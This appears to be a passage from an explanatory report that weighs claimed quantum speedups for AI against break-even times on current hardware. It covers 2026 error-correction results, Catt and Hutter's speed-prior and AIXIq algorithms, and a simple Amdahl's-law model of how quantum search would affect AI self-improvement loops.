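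Incudini and Mazzola found an even larger speedup for a different task. The task is to sample states of a magnetic model so that low-energy states appear more often, according to a fixed formula. Like simulated annealing, the standard classical method proposes random changes and accepts or rejects each one. Earlier quantum walks sped this up quadratically. Incudini and Mazzola combine a quantum walk with a short quantum simulation that proposes the changes, which reduces the number of steps to roughly the sixth root of the classical number. They estimate that this lowers the break-even time from about 1,000 years to less than a day.

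They calculated the classical step counts exactly only for systems of up to ten spins, and the break-even point is far beyond that size. They also compared the quantum method with a single random walk on a specialised chip, not with many running in parallel. The method could be useful where candidates have informative scores, but the square-root bound still applies when the only guide is a pass/fail checker whose workings can't be inspected.

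Other researchers are working on making every quantum program run faster. McArdle and colleagues review several ways to do this:

- Transversal gates act directly on matching physical qubits in two logical qubits. They need only a few rounds of error checking, while the usual surface-code method needs about as many rounds as the code distance.
- Additional factories supply magic states faster.
- Gate teleportation uses extra qubits to start operations before earlier ones have finished.

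With enough extra qubits, the main remaining limit is the reaction time, the time the machine takes to measure a qubit, decode the result and choose the next operation. McArdle and colleagues assume a reaction time of 1 µs in their resource estimates.

They also collected published estimates for a range of problems and recalculated the running times using the same assumptions for each. Factoring a 2,048-bit number takes 1 to 2 days and pricing a financial option takes 3.7 days, but optimising an investment portfolio takes 2.4 × 10^17 years. Newer techniques could reduce the portfolio figure substantially.

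### Quantum hardware in 2026

Error correction made rapid progress in 2026. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, tested it on Helios, Quantinuum's 98-qubit machine, which uses barium ions as qubits. They stored one logical qubit in 7, 19 and then 37 ions, plus extra ions for the error checks. The logical qubit's error rate fell by a factor of about 12 with each increase, reaching about five errors per million rounds. The final rate comes from only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds, so it could be off by a factor of about two.

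In comparable tests, Google's superconducting chip Willow had 772 errors per million rounds, according to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) reports that the physical two-qubit gates on Helios typically fail about 8 times in 10,000 uses.

Calculating with logical qubits is harder than storing information in them. Logical two-qubit operations on Helios failed about 7 times in 100,000, more than ten times as often as storage did per round. These tests did not include magic states, which a Toffoli gate requires.

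*Bringing the magic* (Rosenfeld and Gidney, 2026) announced Google's progress with magic state cultivation, a method that prepares a magic state in a small code and discards it if the checks show an error. *Google cuts quantum error rate 40-fold with magic state technique* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the method used 54 of Willow's 105 qubits and reduced the error rate about 40-fold, to roughly one in 10,000. Only 8% of attempts passed the checks, according to Exame's *Google reduz erros em etapa-chave da computação quântica* (2026). The QAOA estimate requires magic states with an error rate of about one in a trillion.

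IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago ran the largest logical computation among these results, a circuit with 70 logical qubits, 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, in about 15 minutes. Logical errors were ten times rarer than physical errors. The task was to produce samples that are hard to simulate classically, not to solve a search problem.

Other groups have worked on different parts of the machine. Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) describes a fault-tolerant system of 448 neutral atoms. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) describes a code that stores two logical qubits in 20 ions on Helios. Enlarging the code to that size cut the error rate by a factor of 4.5. In December, Quantinuum (2026) reported a computation on Helios in which graphics processors decoded errors fast enough to guide the next operations.

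Quantinuum plans to have a fully fault-tolerant machine, Apollo, in 2029. It projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with error rates of one in a trillion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026). The US Department of Energy aims for 100 logical qubits and 100,000 "hard" operations by the end of 2028, according to OKDIARIO's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits*. OKDIARIO reports that 438 such operations have been achieved so far, slightly fewer than the 468 T gates in IBM's announcement.

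The most accurate machines are not the fastest. A round on Helios takes several milliseconds, compared with about 1.1 µs on superconducting chips. The Helios figure follows from tests by Lavasani and colleagues, in which neural-network decoders took 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds per round, about a tenth of the time Helios needs. Babbush and colleagues assumed 0.1 milliseconds per round for future ion machines, which gives 17 milliseconds per Toffoli gate in the surface code. At that speed, the sorting search would take about 28,000 years to break even against one core. Codes that need fewer rounds per gate would reduce this time.

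### Break-even with current figures

Superconducting chips give the shortest break-even times. Under the assumptions of McArdle and colleagues, each Toffoli gate takes 27.5 µs, with rounds of 1.1 µs, a code distance of 25 and one gate every 25 rounds. That is about six times faster than the 2021 estimate, so the break-even time for a quadratic speedup falls by a factor of 38. The table applies this to the sorting example, which is again a new calculation. The last row assumes that only the reaction time limits gate speed.

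| Time per Toffoli gate | 330 µs per classical test, 1 core | 330 µs, 3,000 cores | 1 µs per classical test, 1 core | 1 µs, 3,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 µs | 2.8 years | 8,300 years | 920 years | 2.7 million years |
| 27.5 µs | 27 days | 220 years | 24 years | 72,000 years |
| 1 µs | 51 minutes | 105 days | 12 days | 95 years |

Nobody has yet run Toffoli gates at these speeds with the required accuracy. Such long searches would also need a code distance above 25, which could roughly double the times in the middle row.

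A larger quantum computer could instead run the twenty tests side by side, making each query up to 20 times faster and the break-even time up to 400 times shorter. With 27.5 µs gates and a 1 µs classical checker, the search would then break even against 3,000 cores after about 180 years. With 1 µs gates, it would break even after about three months, but the machine would need enough factories to supply 20 million magic states per second.

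Even the easiest case in the middle row, the 27-day search against one core, is far beyond current machines:

| | Achieved by December 2026 | Needed for the 27-day search |
|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits in one computation | 70 | several thousand |
| Gates that use a magic state | 468 | about 80 billion |
| Error rate of a magic state | about 1 in 10,000 | below 1 in 100 billion |

The search needs several thousand logical qubits because the circuit keeps a record of every step of all twenty tests until it can undo them. A quantum computer that reached the Department of Energy's target of 100,000 hard operations could complete about a tenth of one query.

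## Testing claims of exponential gains for general AI

On the quantum hardware engineers expect to build, an algorithm with a quadratic speedup must run for years before it overtakes a classical one, while an algorithm with an exponential speedup could do so almost at once. Some researchers have proposed exponential speedups for general AI, meaning systems that can handle many kinds of problem. One of the most detailed proposals is Catt and Hutter's work on Solomonoff induction.

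### Predicting with every program

Solomonoff induction predicts how a sequence continues by considering all the programs that could have produced it so far, giving more weight to shorter ones. If a program can describe the source of the data, the expected squared errors add up to a finite total, at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Solomonoff showed that no computable method can match this guarantee, so every practical version lacks it, whether it runs on a quantum or a classical computer.

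Catt and Hutter worked with a simplified form of the speed prior, a variant by Jürgen Schmidhuber that also gives less weight to slow programs. For a string x of n bits, their form considers only n-bit programs and adds up n² terms:

S(x) = s₁/2 + s₂/4 + s₃/8 + …

Here s₁ is the share of all n-bit programs whose output begins with x after one step, s₂ the share after two steps, and so on. Given the weather record 0101000, where 1 means sunny, a predictor estimates the probability of sun tomorrow by dividing S(01010001) by S(0101000).

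Most of the work lies in finding the shares. Running all 2^n programs for each time limit takes about n⁴ × 2^n steps.

### A quadratic speedup by counting

Each round of Grover's algorithm rotates the quantum state by an angle that depends on the share of programs that pass. Quantum counting measures this angle by phase estimation and uses it to calculate how many programs pass. If K of N programs pass, K can be estimated to within about √K in a number of rounds proportional to √N. For example, if a million 40-bit programs print x, about six million rounds give an estimate that is off by roughly a thousand. A classical computer needs on the order of N tests for the same accuracy, even if it tests programs at random.

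Catt and Hutter use quantum counting to reduce the total to about n⁴ × 2^(n/2) steps. The quadratic speedup is real but has the same practical drawbacks as Grover's algorithm, including long break-even times. They also note that, because program length and running time are limited, the result is not guaranteed to be close to the full speed prior.

Catt and Hutter consider an exponential speedup for S unlikely, because counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist. A machine that could quickly count the passing programs for any checker could also solve NP-complete problems, by seeing whether the count is zero. They conjecture that calculating S is as hard as the hardest counting problems of this kind, but they have not proved it.

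### The "exponential" algorithm

Their second method accepts a cruder estimate in return for a running time that no longer grows exponentially with n. It adapts the Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm, which solves an artificial problem. Suppose a checker either fails every n-bit program or passes exactly half of them. A classical computer that must be certain which case it faces may need 2^(n−1) + 1 tests, while a quantum computer needs one query:

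1. Apply a Hadamard gate to each of n qubits that start at 0.
2. Run the checker, which flips the sign of each passing program's amplitude.
3. Apply the Hadamard gates again and measure.

The final amplitude of the all-zero string is the average of all the signs. If every program fails, the average is 1 and the measurement always gives the all-zero string. If half of them pass, the signs cancel and the measurement never gives that string.

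For any other share s of passing programs, the average sign is 1 − 2s, so the all-zero string appears with probability (1 − 2s)². Catt and Hutter repeat the procedure and estimate s from how often the string appears. They prove that about 1/ε² repetitions are enough to get within ε of s with high probability, however many programs there are. For ε = 0.01 that is about 10,000 repetitions, whereas going through all 60-bit programs would take 10^18 tests.

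They also explain that this breaks down for random-looking strings, where S may be as small as 2^(−n), so ε has to be at least that small. Their bound on the running time then grows as 2^(2n), which is worse than trying every program. A tighter calculation gives about 2^n repetitions, which is still no improvement. Predicting the next bit has the same problem, because it requires dividing one tiny number by another.

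An estimate of S with an error of 0.01 is useless for nearly every string. The values of S for all n-bit strings add up to at most 1, so at most 100 of the 2^60 strings of 60 bits can have a value of 0.01 or more. For all the others, a program that always outputs 0 already achieves that accuracy.

### What random sampling achieves

The following comparison does not come from a published paper. A classical computer can pick n-bit programs at random, run each one and count how many print x. After 10,000 tries, the measured share is within 0.01 of the true share about 95% of the time, whatever the value of n. Reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε² tries, the same formula as for the quantum method.

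The quantum method has a small advantage. One classical test finds a matching program with probability s, the share of programs that match. One quantum run gives a result other than all zeros with probability 4s(1 − s). When s is small, this is nearly four times s, so the quantum method needs only about a quarter as many runs. But each quantum run also has to undo its computation, so the method saves only about half the computing steps, before accounting for slower quantum gates.

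| Method | Runs for an error of 0.01 | Runs for an error of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing all 60-bit programs | 10^18 (exact) | 10^18 (exact) |
| Classical random sampling | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Adapted Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm | about 2,500 | about 25 million |
| Quantum counting | a few hundred | about 30,000 |

The gain is exponential only compared with testing every program. Quantum counting, which underlies the same paper's more modest claim, beats the "exponential" algorithm at every accuracy in the table because its number of rounds grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

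In the sorting example, 10,000 random 40-bit programs would almost certainly include none that pass the tests. Random sampling and the adapted algorithm would both estimate the share of passing programs at about 0, give or take 0.01, so neither would show whether any program passes.

### From prediction to an agent

To avoid dividing tiny numbers, Catt and Hutter define a "quasi-conditional" speed prior. In the ordinary version, a program has to produce the past sequence y and then the prediction x. In the new version, the program receives y as input, so it no longer needs to contain the information in y. A larger share of programs may then succeed, so a moderate ε would be enough.

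They conjecture that the new quantity is close enough to the original to give good predictions, but they have not ruled out sequences for which the shares are still tiny. Random sampling works here too, since a classical computer can give y to randomly chosen programs and count how many print the prediction, which again takes about 1/ε² tries. If changing the definition makes the problem easier, it does so for both classical and quantum computers.

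The wider aim is to approximate AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an optimal agent. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations and rewards, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Catt and Hutter propose AIXIq, which uses the quasi-conditional prior, and conjecture that it behaves much like AIXI with the speed prior. They describe it as exponentially faster in n, the number of bits in each observation or action.

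They acknowledge that the running time also grows exponentially with the numbers of possible actions and observations and with the planning horizon. Suppose an agent has 4 actions and 16 possible observations, each four bits long, and plans ten steps ahead. The bound for the classical algorithm contains the factor 2^40, while the bound for AIXIq contains 2^1280 because it sets the allowed error ε extremely low to stop errors from accumulating across all possible futures. This example has 2^60 sequences of actions and observations. Even if an error of 2^(−60) were enough, the factor would be 2^120.

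### Quantum AIXI

In *Quantum AIXI*, a different project with a similar name, Perrier (2025) asks what an ideal agent would look like if its surroundings were a quantum system. The agent can manipulate or measure that system, and each measurement changes what the agent can observe later. The agent weights each possible quantum environment by the length of its shortest description, as AIXI does with classical environments.

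Perrier makes no general claim about speed. He calls the agent impractical, leaves computational complexity to later work and lists the conditions for a quantum advantage as an open question. In an appendix, he describes a favourable case in which the environment sends photons through a random optical network and reports where they come out. Under standard assumptions, no fast classical algorithm can reproduce the resulting probabilities. A quantum device can efficiently produce samples from them, but nobody knows how to make it calculate the individual probabilities efficiently. Perrier also argues in the appendix that a classical agent could do nearly as well in environments with little entanglement.

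A quantum environment also makes learning harder. The agent cannot copy an unknown state to repeat a measurement on it, and describing an arbitrary state of n qubits can take on the order of 2^n bits. Perrier gives a formula for how quickly the agent's beliefs should approach the truth, but only sketches a proof and says a full one is still missing.

### Questions for any claimed speedup

The work on the speed prior suggests seven questions to ask about a claim. The table answers them for Catt and Hutter's exponential algorithm.

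| Question | Answer for the exponential algorithm |
|---|---|
| What is the classical baseline? | Testing every program, although random sampling is far faster |
| What kind of error does it allow? | A fixed amount, however small the true answer is |
| Does it save queries or total time? | Both, compared with testing every program |
| Does it save time or memory? | Time |
| For which inputs does it work? | Strings that a fairly large share of programs print |
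| How does the data get in? | The string is short and forms part of the circuit |
| Is it proved? | The error bound is proved, but the usefulness for prediction is a conjecture |

The Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm's advantage over a classical computer looks much smaller if the classical computer is allowed to make rare mistakes. If half of all programs pass, the chance that 20 randomly chosen programs all fail is about one in a million. Twenty tests are therefore nearly always enough, even for 60-bit programs, where certainty could require about 6 × 10^17 tests.

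Other claims turn on different questions:

| Claimed exponential gain | Question that matters most | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Film recommendations | How does the data get in? | At most a polynomial speedup, because Tang's classical algorithm can use the same stored tree |
| Training large models by solving linear equations | What is the baseline? | At most about 100 times faster per 100 steps, because the method still computes a gradient |
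| Classifying data with quantum oracle sketching | Does it save time or memory? | A large saving in memory, but not in time |
| Factoring | Is it proved? | An exponential gain over every known classical method, though a better one could exist |

The claim of an exponential quantum gain is well supported for factoring. The input is a single number, the output is short and easy to check, and the quantum algorithm works on every number. But the algorithm solves one specific problem, so its success is not evidence for a similar gain in general program search.

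### Does superposition try every answer at once?

Catt and Hutter write that the exponential speedup of the Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm comes from evaluating the function on a superposition of all inputs. Popular accounts often go further and describe a quantum computer as trying all answers at once. The usual argument is that n qubits have 2^n amplitudes, so each extra qubit doubles the machine's power.

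The same argument would apply to coins. Describing all the possible results of 60 coin tosses takes 2^60 probabilities, and each extra coin doubles that number. If a computer uses the tosses to choose a program and tests it, a full description of the process includes the probabilities of all 2^60 possible test results, even though the computer has tested only one program. Catt and Hutter themselves compare a quantum computer to a probabilistic one with amplitudes in place of probabilities.

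Unlike the probabilities of coin flips, quantum amplitudes can cancel, but how much they cancel depends on how many programs pass. The Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm works in one query because half the signs flip, so the contributions to the all-zero string cancel completely. If only one of 2^60 programs passes, one sign flips and the average of the signs barely changes. The probability of measuring anything other than all zeros is then about 4 in 2^60. That is only four times the chance that a randomly chosen program passes, even though the query covered every program in superposition.

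### Quantum computing and superintelligence

Two works sometimes cited for linking quantum computing to superintelligence say very little about the link. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimates that matching the human brain takes between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, and asks when computers will reach that speed. He mentions quantum computing only in a note, as a longer-term possibility. The paper also assumes that quantum effects play no important role in human thought.

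Bostrom describes a self-improvement loop in which AI systems that match humans would help build better ones, which would then help build still better ones. Even without better software, doubling hardware speed would make such a system think twice as fast. This reasoning does not apply to quantum computers, which are slow at ordinary operations and gain only where a quantum algorithm takes far fewer steps than a classical one.

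Goertzel (2013), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*, lists "maybe quantum computing" among many technologies, such as robotics and genetic engineering, that could contribute to a technological singularity, but gives AI the main role. Quantum computing is not among the essay's five reasons to expect advanced general AI soon, which include faster classical computers, better algorithms and progress in cognitive science.

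Catt and Hutter suggest that their algorithms could help make an approximation of AIXI practical if large enough quantum computers exist. For the algorithm with the claimed exponential speedup, the comparison with random sampling removes most of the support for this suggestion. The quadratic speedup remains, but the running time still grows exponentially.

In *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, Sevilla and Moreno (2019) argue that quantum computing is best seen as extra computing power. They say it has mainly sped up solutions to problems that researchers had already stated precisely, and has not produced new ways of stating problems. They therefore expect it to make some slow AI algorithms practical, but not to give new theoretical insight into how to build AI.

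Extra classical computing power speeds up almost any program, but quantum speedups range from none to exponential depending on the problem, so a quantum computer is not a general accelerator. Quantum research has also produced new classical methods, which are useful even to people who never run a quantum computer. Tang, for example, found a classical recommendation algorithm by studying a quantum one.

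### The case for a large effect

Several developments could make quantum computing matter more for AI than a quadratic speedup suggests. One is a speedup of a higher power. With a fourth-power speedup, a search through 60-bit programs would take about 33,000 steps, compared with a billion for a quadratic speedup, and would break even far sooner. The fitted formula for QAOA on random 8-SAT gives a fourth-power speedup over a strong classical solver. A search that uses only pass/fail answers cannot achieve this, so program search would need structure that a quantum algorithm can exploit and classical solvers do not already use.

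Researchers may also discover better algorithms, because the known limits mostly concern the number of queries to the checker and do not cover algorithms that read its code. Few people expected a fast factoring algorithm before Shor published one.

AI systems could speed up such discoveries, since they already write quantum programs and prove theorems about quantum speedups. But they also search for classical algorithms, and a classical algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. More research could therefore either widen the gap between quantum and classical computers or close it, as dequantisation did for recommendations.

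Quantum computers could also help AI without quantum search, by generating training data. They are well suited to simulating molecules and materials, where they may be exponentially faster than classical machines. An ordinary neural network could be trained on the results and then predict the properties of new materials without a quantum computer. This avoids the loading problem because the quantum computer generates the data itself, and each simulation has to return only a few numbers.

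The amount of data would be modest at first. If one simulation takes an hour, one machine produces about 8,800 examples a year, and a thousand machines produce 8.8 million. These examples could be valuable in chemistry, where accurate data is scarce. They might also help AI indirectly by leading to better materials for computer chips, but they would do little to improve a model's ability to write a sorting program.

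### What a speedup does to a self-improvement loop

A self-improving system repeatedly looks for a promising change, tests it and keeps it if it helps. The calculations below are a simple model of this cycle and do not come from a published paper.

Suppose that looking for changes takes a fraction f of each cycle and experiments take the rest. If a quantum computer makes the search s times faster and leaves the experiments alone, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

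1 / (1 − f + f/s).

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law.

| Share of time spent on search | Search 10 times faster | Search 1,000 times faster | Search takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to produce and test 80 agents, or roughly four hours per agent. If a tenth of that time went into searching for changes to the agents, an instant search would shorten the run only from 14 days to 12.6. The tests, which run coding agents on real software, would still take place on classical computers.

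Speeding up every cycle by the same factor also does not by itself make the loop accelerate more sharply. If the first cycle takes 30 days and each improvement makes the next cycle 10% shorter, all the cycles together take 300 days. Making every cycle 1.11 times faster reduces the total to 270 days, but each cycle is still 10% shorter than the one before.

The effect is larger if search takes nearly all the time and each improvement is harder to find than the last. Suppose the first improvement takes two tests to find, the second four, the third eight, and so on. In a billion steps, a classical search reaches about the 30th improvement and a quantum search about the 60th, if a quantum round takes no longer than a classical test. If both kinds of computer double in speed every year, the classical search gains about one improvement a year and the quantum search about two. This is the most favourable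 case for a quadratic speedup, and it requires an unguided search whose tests all fit inside the quantum circuit.

Grover's algorithm provides its gain only once. A system that already uses it cannot apply it again to reduce √N steps to the fourth root of N, because the square-root bound rules this out. Later improvements have to come from faster hardware, a better checker or better guesses about which changes will work.

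Amplitude amplification also saves less when a larger share of proposals work, so quantum search helps less as a loop makes its AI better at proposing changes.

A developer could use the faster quantum search to find candidates that do well in a quick simulation, then run full experiments on only the best. If this raised the success rate of experiments from one in ten to one in five, it would halve the number of experiments needed per improvement. The benefit depends on how well the simulation predicts real results. Classical computers can screen candidates in the same way, so a quantum computer helps only when the search is large enough to pass the break-even point.
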